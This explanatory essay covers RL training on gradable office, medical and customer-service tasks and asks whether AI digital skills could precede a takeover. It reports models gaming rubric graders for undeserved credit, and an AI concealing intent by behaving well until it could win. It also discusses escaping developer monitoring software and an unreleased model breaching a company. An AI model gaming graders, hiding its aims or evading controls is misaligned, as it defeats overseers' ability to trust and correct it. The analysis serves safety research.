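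Acting on a live system is also risky because nobody can reset it like a training container. An agent that deletes the wrong files from a company's database can turn a short interruption into a permanent loss. An agent that fixes half of outages and asks for help with the rest might be more useful than one that fixes 90% but makes the other 10% much worse, even though it would score lower on a pass-or-fail test.

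Developers can make part of this work easy to check by copying a system, breaking something on purpose, and having a program test whether the service recovers. A model could then practise on thousands of simulated outages. But a copy doesn't fully reproduce the behaviour of real customers or the unwritten reasons behind a company's choices. AISI's engineers needed to know such reasons to recognise which of the reported configuration errors were deliberate.

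The UK Government's *When AI leaves the lab* similarly warns that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real use. To measure the lag in incident response, researchers could give a model the same fault in two forms. One would include a description of the fault and a broken machine that nobody is using. The other would provide only the alarms, while simulated customers kept using the service.

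The gap may be smaller for diagnosis than for repair. On Zero Energy, the successful models had only a goal and had to work out how an unfamiliar network behaved. They tested hypotheses and combined what they learned from different machines, as an engineer does when tracing the cause of an outage. But they could experiment without harming customers, which an engineer repairing a live service usually can't do.

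## Can the same training be extended to messier work?

Developers can extend this training to any work they find a way to grade, and they are now building graders for office work, medical advice and customer service. AI's skill at work that ends in a document or a database entry may therefore catch up with its software skill. Catching up will probably take longer for work that depends on other people's reactions or on the physical world.

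To make messier work gradable, developers build copies of office software and check what the model did in them, have a language model grade answers against written criteria, or have language models play customers and colleagues.

### Copies of office software

Public repositories give developers ready-made places to practise programming, but nothing similar exists for a company's calendar or accounts. A developer has to build a copy, roughly as follows:

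1. Programmers build a working imitation of the application and fill it with invented data.
2. A task writer, often someone from the profession, writes an instruction and records what the data should look like afterwards.
3. The model works in the copy until it submits.
4. A program compares the final data with the expected result and gives a score.
5. The system restores the original data for the next attempt.

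Suppose the instruction is to move a budget review to the first hour when all four attendees are free. The program checks the meeting's new time and attendees, and confirms that no other meeting has changed. But it can't check whether the model should have asked the finance director before moving her meeting, because the calendar doesn't record that.

Barber and Denain describe similar checks, such as a grader that compares the pivot table a model makes in a copy of Excel with a reference solution. One copied application can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often supports only one. A founder who sells environments told them that "enterprise workflows are going to explode this year", referring to office tasks such as filing reports or updating customer records.

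Many of the copied websites are poor. A researcher at an AI developer said there are good reasons to copy websites, but "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", meaning they let an AI write it without carefully checking the result. If the search filter on a copied travel site doesn't work, training teaches the model to avoid search filters.

Better coding models could make good copies cheaper to build. In February 2026, the programmer Simon Willison described a team whose coding agents build imitations of commercial office services. Companies publish small programs, called client libraries, that other software uses to communicate with their services. The team tells its agents to make each copy fully compatible with the most popular of these libraries. Copying a service then becomes a coding task with an automatic check, so progress in software can help developers train models for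 other work. The check covers only how the copy responds to other programs, so a copy with unrealistic data can still pass.

Even in a good copy, an agent's success can depend heavily on how the task is worded. The data company Turing built Calendar Gym, in which an agent schedules meetings and can see only part of other people's calendars. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026), agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the task gave the exact identifier of each calendar, but only about 40% of the time when it used ordinary language. Unclear instructions are one thing that makes a task messy, but a program can grade both versions, so developers can train agents on the harder one.

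Training in such copies improves models. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes Surge AI's simulation of a customer-support organisation, with over 2,500 records and 23 tools. After one pass through the training tasks, a model's success rate on held-out tasks rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. By the same conversion as before, that is about 0.9 doublings of the time horizon, the same as the gain on DeepSWE from Surge AI's coding tasks. The comparison favours the office training, because its test tasks came from the same simulated company as its training tasks. On three outside benchmarks, the model gained 4.5 to 7.4 points.

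*AgentMercury* (2026) reports that a system can also generate business environments automatically. Training on them improved a small model's performance in seven of eight kinds of company workflow that it hadn't practised.

### Rubric rewards

A program can't check whether medical advice is sound. For such tasks, developers use a rubric, a list of criteria for one particular question, and have a language model decide which criteria an answer meets. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, calculate the reward as

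$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where *c*ⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion *j* and 0 otherwise, and *w*ⱼ is the criterion's weight. A test suite is then a rubric with a single criterion that a program checks.

One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150 at first because correcting the acidosis too quickly can cause complications. The table shows how a model's answer would score, using the weights from the experiments, if it recommended all 780.

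| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 | 1.0 | No |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | No |
| Shows the calculation and then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | Only the first half |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes |
| Interprets the base deficit as a reason for caution | 0.3 | No |
| Warns about correcting too quickly | 0.9 | No |

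A strict grader gives the answer 1.7 out of 5.3, or 0.32, while a careless one that accepts half of the fourth criterion gives it 0.45. GRPO would reinforce this bad advice if the model's other answers scored lower.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, about 20,000 science questions, with 16 answers to each. Language models wrote the rubrics, using reference answers as a guide, and GPT-4o-mini graded the answers. The best version gave the grader the whole rubric and asked for one overall rating from 1 to 10. Models trained this way scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench than models trained on ratings made without a rubric, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

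In a smaller experiment, they trained on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Overall rating | 23.9% |
| Overall rating, with a reference answer for the grader | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

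Rubrics written without expert help were about as useful as showing the grader a reference answer. Rubrics that drew on a reference answer were better, and about as good as rubrics written by people. So experts may only need to write one good answer per question, much as programmers write tests once and use them to check many attempts.

#### How models exploit the grader

GPT-4o-mini supplied both the training rewards and the final HealthBench grades in the 2025 experiments, so some of the gain could come from learning what that grader accepts. The multiple-choice result doesn't have this problem.

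Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) investigated this at Scale AI, where Gunjal and colleagues had done their work, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a similar model, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. Three frontier models from different companies then judged the same answers against the same rubrics. At regular points in training, the researchers counted how many of the criteria that the training grader had just begun to accept were rejected by all three judges.

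| Grader used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Late in training with the weak grader, the model therefore mostly learned to earn undeserved credit. This is worse than Chuyifei Zhang's result for short Python problems, where false rewards did not become more common during training. Still, the model's HealthBench score rose until step 200 and had lost only a quarter of that gain by step 450, so even a weak grader is useful if the developer stops training in time.

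The graders accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, as in the bicarbonate example, answers that never stated the required point, and answers that were merely on the right topic. The stronger grader made about a seventh as many errors, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same.

The rubrics were incomplete, so even a perfect grader would not have solved the problem. After the model's medical training with the strong grader, judges using the rubric preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions. Without a rubric, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

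About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer. It is much harder to list every way an answer could be misleading or bloated. The judges were all language models, which could share a bias. The researchers also trained only one model for each combination of grader and subject.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a known bias in the grading to measure the harm directly. One language model graded each answer normally, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature, such as praising itself. Without the bonus, training raised a small model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for self-praise, training lowered the score from 42.8 to 36.1.

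The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight set-ups, starting between step 68 and step 478. It started earlier when the rewarded feature already tended to occur in good answers. This suggests that a model finds a grader's bias fastest when the bias favors something that looks like quality, such as thoroughness. The planted bonus was large, though, and a real grader's biases may be weaker.

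#### Possible repairs

A better grader would help but costs more to run. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a cheaper remedy, ignoring a random part of each rubric at every training step. All answers to a question are still graded on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable, but the model can't keep optimising for one fixed list. Dropping 30–50% of the criteria worked best. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs the rubrics before training.

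Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training. They showed the model a rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely the same model would have been to write those answers without the rubric. When this likelihood stopped rising, the model had stopped learning from the rubric. The likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the best score from the three judges, whereas the training reward kept rising until nearly the end.

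Developers can also combine rubrics with automatic checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of this research, cites an experiment in which training on a mix of problems with known answers and open-ended questions with rubrics worked better than training on either alone.

### Simulated customers and colleagues

When work involves other people, a developer can have a language model play their part. In customer service, for example, the simulated customer gets a private description of what she wants, what she knows and how patient she is. The agent sees only her messages, so it has to ask for the details it needs. It also has to look up her order in the copied software and apply the company's rules. At the end, a program checks whether the agent issued the correct refund, or another model grades the conversation.

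An early benchmark, *TheAgentCompany*, put agents in a copy of a small software company where they had to talk to co-workers. The best agent completed 30% of the tasks. Newer simulations are much larger. *Introducing CEO Bench* (Weichsel, 2026) describes Cirrus Sleep, a fictional bedding company that Turing built with more than 1,100 files of accounts, contracts and staff records. WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces to Train the Next Generation*, citing a report in The Atlantic, reports that such workplaces now include disputes and office gossip. A simulation for legal work contains over 100 documents about a death in an assisted-living facility.

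A simulated customer may be more patient and consistent than a real one, or reveal information too easily. An agent could also learn to say whatever persuades a language model, which would raise its training score even if it got no better at helping people. Rewarding the agent only for what ends up in the company's records reduces this risk, but doesn't show whether a real customer would have hung up.

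The builders' assumptions also become part of the training. Cirrus Sleep's invented employees often burn out and rarely take time off, so a model might learn to treat both as normal.

Surge AI's training raised scores by 7.4 points on τ²-Bench Retail, a benchmark of retail customer service. But language models play the customers in this benchmark too, so the gain shows only that the skill carries over from one simulation to another.

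### Slow feedback

A simulation can show immediately whether an agent issued a refund, but a company may have to wait a month to learn whether the customer came back. A round of reinforcement learning can't finish until its results arrive. The illustrative table below assumes 64 parallel attempts per round and counts only the wait for the outcome. The last column uses the 10,400 rounds of DeepSeek's R1-Zero run.

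| Wait for the outcome | Rounds per year | Attempts per year | Time for 10,400 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 52,560 | 3.4 million | 72 days |
| 1 day | 365 | 23,360 | 28 years |
| 1 month | 12 | 768 | 867 years |

Running more attempts at once does not solve this. With 6,400 parallel attempts, the developer would get 76,800 monthly outcomes a year, but the model could still build on what it had learned only 12 times.

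The developer could start a new batch every day without waiting for the last one to finish, but each update would then use attempts by a month-old version of the model. Kourabi and Patel describe a milder form, in which developers update the weights while slow attempts are still running. This can double the number of updates in the same time, but doubling is far too little to make up for a month's delay.

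A commenter on the Redwood Research blog asks whether training for month-long jobs would require month-long attempts. It wouldn't always, because models often work faster than people and a simulation can skip the days spent waiting for a reply. But a shortcut like this replaces the real outcome with a faster substitute, and it works only if the substitute is accurate enough.

**Simulation** requires the developer to know what determines the outcome and be able to reproduce it. Periodic Labs, a startup that wants to build an AI scientist, plans to test ideas in increasingly accurate simulators and then in its own laboratory. Laboratory results can correct the simulators' errors, but Kourabi and Patel estimate that a single biological experiment costs hundreds to thousands of dollars. At $500 each, 64 attempts would cost $32,000. Robots can make the experiments faster and more consistent, but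 cells still take time to grow.

**Intermediate scores** reward steps along the way, such as a sound experimental plan or a clear sales proposal. If a grader can score each step within a day, the model gets 365 rounds of feedback a year instead of 12. This assumes that good steps lead to good results. If nobody knows which sales proposals win customers, the model will learn to write proposals that merely look good. The grader may also be biased.

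**Learned predictors** predict a final outcome from early information, such as whether a customer will return, given the transcript of a call. They need many past cases with known outcomes. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from about 170,000 known structures, but no company has records of that many comparable reorganisations. Even a good predictor is reliable only for cases like those it learned from, and reinforcement learning pushes the model towards unusual cases that the predictor overrates. DeepSeek limited its use of learned rewards for a similar reason.

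A developer can also reuse records of past work. Shivam's *AI agents are turning past work into test beds and reusable knowledge* describes a Google project, Dream-RSI, that turns the history of an agent's earlier search into a simulator, so researchers can test a new search strategy without repeating the work. The project improves how an agent searches, without necessarily changing the model's weights. The history contains only the results of choices the earlier agent made, so it can't show where a completely new choice would have led.

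### How much work can be made gradable?

Optimists think nearly any work can be graded with enough effort. Rubrics can describe quality where no test exists, and better coding models make simulated workplaces cheaper to build. Developers are also paying for this kind of training. Inc. Russia reports that four of the five big American developers of closed models are customers of Halluminate, a nine-person startup that builds environments for financial work. In February 2026, Scale AI said that nearly half of its new training-data projects involved RL environments.

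Sceptics reply that the most valuable parts of many jobs are tacit, social or physical. Tacit skills are hard to put in a rubric because people can't fully write them down. Gunjal and colleagues found some evidence of this difficulty when removing the rubric criteria about mistakes to avoid made no difference to their results, perhaps because a model can't easily predict which mistakes matter.

Understanding AI's *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* uses robotics to explain why social and physical work can be harder to train AI for than programming. Robots can learn to walk in a simulation because the floor doesn't react to them. Hammering a nail is harder to learn in simulation, since small errors in the simulated forces can teach a technique that fails with a real hammer. Programming is like walking, because a programming language follows the same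 exact rules in training and in use. Most office jobs involve other people, whose behaviour is much harder to simulate than a hammer's. The article argues that AI is therefore unlikely to overrun law or finance in 2027 as it did software in 2026.

Results from late 2026 support the optimists on self-contained office work. The best score on GDPval rose from 47.6% to over 85% in about a year. In the original version of the test, experts compare a model's work with a professional's, and the score is the share of tasks on which the model's is at least as good. But the model only receives documents and returns a document, so the test doesn't cover work where a client changes the requirements partway through.

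Longer tasks with changing instructions are still difficult. Halluminate's *RL Environments for Financial Services* describes a benchmark of 88 problems based on real company acquisitions, some of which take hundreds of steps. According to Inc. Russia, the best of seven leading models averaged 51% in August. In one problem, the agent had to revise a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and the minutes of four meetings, while the terms of the deal kept changing. Agents missed required changes or relied on outdated information.

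Despite the 51% average, it may still be possible to train models to do such work, because Halluminate can grade it. The company builds environments around the weaknesses it finds, so it can also use this result to choose what to build next. The rapid rise in success on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects also suggests that models can be trained to do messier work.

These scores cannot settle the dispute over ungradable work, because benchmarks do not include it. A developer could test the sceptics' claim about people by training an agent with simulated customers, then comparing it with the untrained version on real customers and measuring whether their problems stayed solved a month later. If most of the gain in simulation disappeared with real customers, better copies of office software would not be enough to close the gap in work with people.

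Models could also become useful at other work while remaining better at software. Even if their office skills stayed as far behind their coding skills as they are now, an accountant would notice a large change once models could reliably finish a day's accounting work.

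## Would an AI gain the digital skills to seize power before the other skills it needs?

AI models already have some of the digital skills that a takeover would require, notably breaking into computer networks. There is much less evidence that they can manage long projects with other people or guide a beginner through laboratory work. But how easily a skill can be checked doesn't fully explain which skills come first, since models can also out-persuade experts in short written conversations, and persuasion has no unit test. Seizing power would probably take much more than control of computers.

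The argument that digital skill could come dangerously early has four steps:

1. Developers train AI most heavily on digital work that a program can check.
2. Security and infrastructure skills therefore mature early.
3. Some routes to power run mainly through computers.
4. An AI could therefore have part of the competence for a takeover before it has broad competence in the real world.

The argument is only about an AI's ability to take over, not whether it would try. The order in which it gains skills also matters if a person is directing it.

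The evidence on training and benchmarks mostly supports the first two steps, though it is weaker for infrastructure skill than for security skill. The argument works whether security skill comes from coding practice or security training, because a program can check the results of both.

### How much power can an AI gain through a computer?

Holden Karnofsky defends the third step in his essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). He imagines an AI that can do anything a person working remotely can do. Using published estimates of such an AI's cost, he calculates that the computing power used to train it could run several hundred million copies for about a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who attack our civilisation "just by using the Internet", and says we should worry about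 both.

Karnofsky argues that switching off the servers might not stop the AIs, because they could earn money and recruit human allies, who would rent or buy servers for them elsewhere.

His argument depends heavily on the assumption that the AI can do all remote work. Much of that work is messy, and current training favours only the part that a program can check. The table applies this distinction to abilities from his essay, and its entries are rough judgements.

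| Ability | Possible from a computer? | Easy to check in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computer systems | Yes | Yes |
| Earning money | Yes | Partly: a trade has a clear result, but a business takes years |
| Recruiting and keeping human allies | Yes | No |
| Hiding a long operation | Yes | Only with realistic defenders |
| Developing and building military equipment | Only with people or robots | No |

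If a plan needs all of these, the AI's weakest ability limits its chance of success. An AI that almost always succeeds at hacking but has a 5% chance of keeping its allies loyal has at most a 5% chance of success. So Karnofsky's essay is good support for the claim that an AI doesn't need a body to be dangerous, but weak support for the claim that software skill is enough.

People could also supply what the AI lacks. A government or criminal group already has staff, money and buildings, and might need only the AI's technical skill. People using AI could therefore become dangerous well before an AI could seize power alone.

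An AI may need little besides digital skill to escape its developer's control, because developers confine and monitor their models with software. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) warns that a model that can bypass this software and work for a long time without direction could compromise OpenAI's ability to limit all other risks. An AI that escaped would still have to gain power, but its developer could no longer simply stop it.

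Digital skill could also lead to the other skills. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI companies automate programming first. Eli Lifland, a co-author, told Lawfare that their "superhuman coder" would match the best human programmer but be much faster and cheaper. In the scenario, these systems speed up AI research, which then produces AI that is better at everything else. An AI would not have to seize power with programming skill alone, because the missing skills would soon follow.

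*AI 2027* gave 2027 as its "most likely" guess for fully autonomous coding. In the Irish Examiner article *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, the risk management expert Malcolm Murray says that many people have since moved their own forecasts later as they realised "how jagged AI performance is". Performance is jagged when a model is strong at some tasks and weak at others. This fits the claim that digital skill comes early, but it also suggests that progress in programming doesn't quickly produce the other skills.

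Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish an AI's capability from its power to change the world around it, and they expect organisations to take decades to adopt AI widely. By this reasoning, a model with excellent security skills controls little until people connect it to important systems and let it act. The argument is weaker if an AI can gain access without permission, and in 2026 models did reach real systems without authorisation. But slow adoption would still limit how much an AI could control after breaking in.

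### Persuasion matured early without unit tests

In four experiments with 6,923 people, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI was better than expert humans at changing people's minds in text conversations (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). We would expect AI to be weak at this if only checkable skills matured early.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI, and rated it again. In the first experiment, the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

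| Human persuaders | AI's advantage, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. With each study estimated separately, the AI's lead shrank from 6.0 to 4.1 points. None of the 275 people in these comparisons was estimated to be more persuasive than the AI.

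The AI's main advantage was how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

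In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

These models' skill probably comes largely from broad knowledge and fast writing, which pretraining and general training can provide. So a dangerous skill can also mature early without training on checkable tasks.

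A short conversation can also be scored within minutes by the change in a participant's rating. A developer could train a model to increase that change, although the cost of paying participants would limit the number of attempts. It is much harder to score whether someone would stay loyal for a year or take a serious personal risk.

The results provide little evidence about this kind of influence. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, a median of ten months later, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, they could no longer detect an effect on donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, and giving away part of a £1 bonus is too small a sacrifice to test that prediction.

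Persuasion still makes the overall argument more worrying, because an AI that is good at both hacking and short conversations could trick an employee into giving it access, even if it couldn't lead a political movement.

### Laboratory work seems to lag

Biology allows a more direct comparison between digital and physical skill, because a model can correctly describe how to do an experiment and still fail to help someone carry it out.

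*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work in biology. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks together modelled how a laboratory makes a virus, but participants practised the steps separately. A random half could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The others had only the internet.

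In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because hand movements are easier to learn from video than from text. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them.

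But the trial can't rule out a useful effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with AI did get further through most of the steps. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

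AI models help beginners much more with the digital part of biology work than with the rest. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on digital biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The gap between digital and other work fits the argument that an AI would gain digital skills before the other skills it needs to seize power.

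AISI's findings on physical work are less reassuring. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus. AISI's internal studies found that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help. The article doesn't report how often novices succeeded without one, so this finding doesn't contradict the trial. Novices may succeed at some hard tasks even if AI makes little difference to whether they finish a whole sequence.

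The trial also used models from mid-2025, when security skill too was far below its late-2026 level, so comparing its result with what models can do to a network today would exaggerate the gap. The AI company Reflection tested its Beam model with beginners in 2026, but the participants only wrote plans. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that laboratory trials of more capable models are at an early stage.

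All these studies measure how much AI helps beginners. An AI with a trained biologist as an ally could achieve more, because the biologist would notice bad advice and know what to ask. The review suggests that people with even basic university training in biology may benefit more from AI help.

### Why did biology reach a danger threshold before cybersecurity?

OpenAI's danger ratings seem to contradict the claim that digital skills come first. The company treated a model as High in biology and chemistry seven months before it treated one as High in cybersecurity.

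| Date | Model | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High in biology and chemistry |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity, still High in biology and chemistry |

But High means different things in the two fields. A model is High in biology if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. It is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing limits on the scale of attacks, for example by carrying out an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. A model can therefore reach the biology threshold by advising a person who does the work, but to reach the cybersecurity threshold it has to do much of the work itself.

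OpenAI also tests biology and cybersecurity skills differently. GPT-5.3-Codex answered questions in the biology tests, such as how to correct a faulty laboratory procedure, while in the cybersecurity tests it had to break into practice systems. All the models OpenAI compared scored below the median expert on one of the biology tests, but such a model can still be useful to a beginner.

Both High ratings were precautions. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The dates therefore show when OpenAI could no longer rule out a danger. That timing depends on its tests and caution as well as the model. A company may reasonably be more cautious about biology, where the worst outcome could be millions of deaths.

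GPT-5.3-Codex also shows how much the definitions matter. OpenAI rated this programming model High in biology but not in AI self-improvement, the category closest to programming. A model is rated High in self-improvement only if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would.

The Critical ratings are easier to compare because in both fields a model can reach that level by acting without human help. In biology, for example, a model qualifies if it can complete the whole process of making a dangerous agent when connected to the right equipment. Astra has reached Critical in cybersecurity, while Notebookcheck reports that its biology and chemistry rating is still High.

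That order fits the argument, although nobody knows whether the two Critical thresholds are equally hard to reach. The ratings also don't show when models became good at persuasion, because OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk when it revised the framework (Fortune, 2025).

### Would early failures give people time to react?

A warning shot is a failure that alarms people but is not a catastrophe. People draw opposite conclusions about warning shots from the idea that AI skills develop unevenly.

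The hopeful view is that an AI with strong digital skills and weak judgement will get caught. It might break into a company but leave obvious traces, or lose the people helping it. People would then see the danger while the AI was still too weak to seize power, and could improve their defences or slow AI development.

The pessimistic view is that the first failures could come shortly before serious danger. By the time people noticed an AI misusing its security skills, those skills would already be mature, and the AI might need only a few more abilities to seize power.

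Uneven skill lengthens the warning period if everything else stays the same, because the AI can cause visible trouble long before it has all the skills it needs to seize power. The period is short only if people miss the early failures or the other skills arrive quickly. The dates in this illustration are invented.

| What happens | First failure people notice | AI has every skill it needs | Time to react |
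|---|---|---|---|
| Digital skill comes early and other skills follow slowly | Year 2 | Year 6 | 4 years |
| People miss the early failures | Year 5 | Year 6 | 1 year |
| Digital skill speeds up AI research | Year 2 | Year 3 | 1 year |

Karnofsky suggests that people are likely to miss the early signs, because an AI that could judge its chances would behave well until it was likely to win. He compares this to a revolution, in which people can quickly go from peace to fighting once they see a chance to act together. The failures people do see would then come mostly from AIs with poor judgement, or from AIs that break rules for more ordinary reasons, such as to get a better test score. In *AI 2027*, people lose time in another way, because AI programmers speed up the research that produces the missing skills.

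In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI's response shows that a warning shot can change a developer's behaviour. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold, and began rewriting the framework that defines its danger ratings. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that the incident made OpenAI realise its safety assumptions had been too weak.

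OpenAI said it was responding both to the breach and to its finding that Astra might have reached the Critical level, so we can't tell how much the company would have done after the breach alone. Its response also covered only its own models. To slow development everywhere, a warning shot would have to persuade competitors and governments too. People could also get used to minor incidents if they became common.

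### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

A model that can find a flaw can help repair it, so better security skill doesn't necessarily help an attacker more than a defender. A defender can also fix a flaw for all of a program's users with one repair, while an attacker has to break into each target. OpenAI says it is working to make security skills as available as possible to defenders, and Anthropic gave defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview.

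Giving defenders early access to a model works only if their repairs reach computers in time. Suppose a model finds 500 flaws in widely used software, and defenders repair 490 of them before attackers get a similar model. An attacker may need only one of the ten that remain. A hospital that installs updates six months late could also still have many of the 490 flaws that defenders repaired. Early access therefore helps most if developers keep equally capable models from attackers for long enough, and if organisations use that time to update their systems.

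Defensive AI is also less useful if it isn't on the defenders' side. Karnofsky argues that if the AIs of many companies and governments share goals that conflict with ours and are willing to coordinate, they won't keep one another in check the way some people expect, and the systems guarding the networks could help the attack. Defenders would need a way to check their own AI's work without trusting it, and people review code much more slowly than models now write it.
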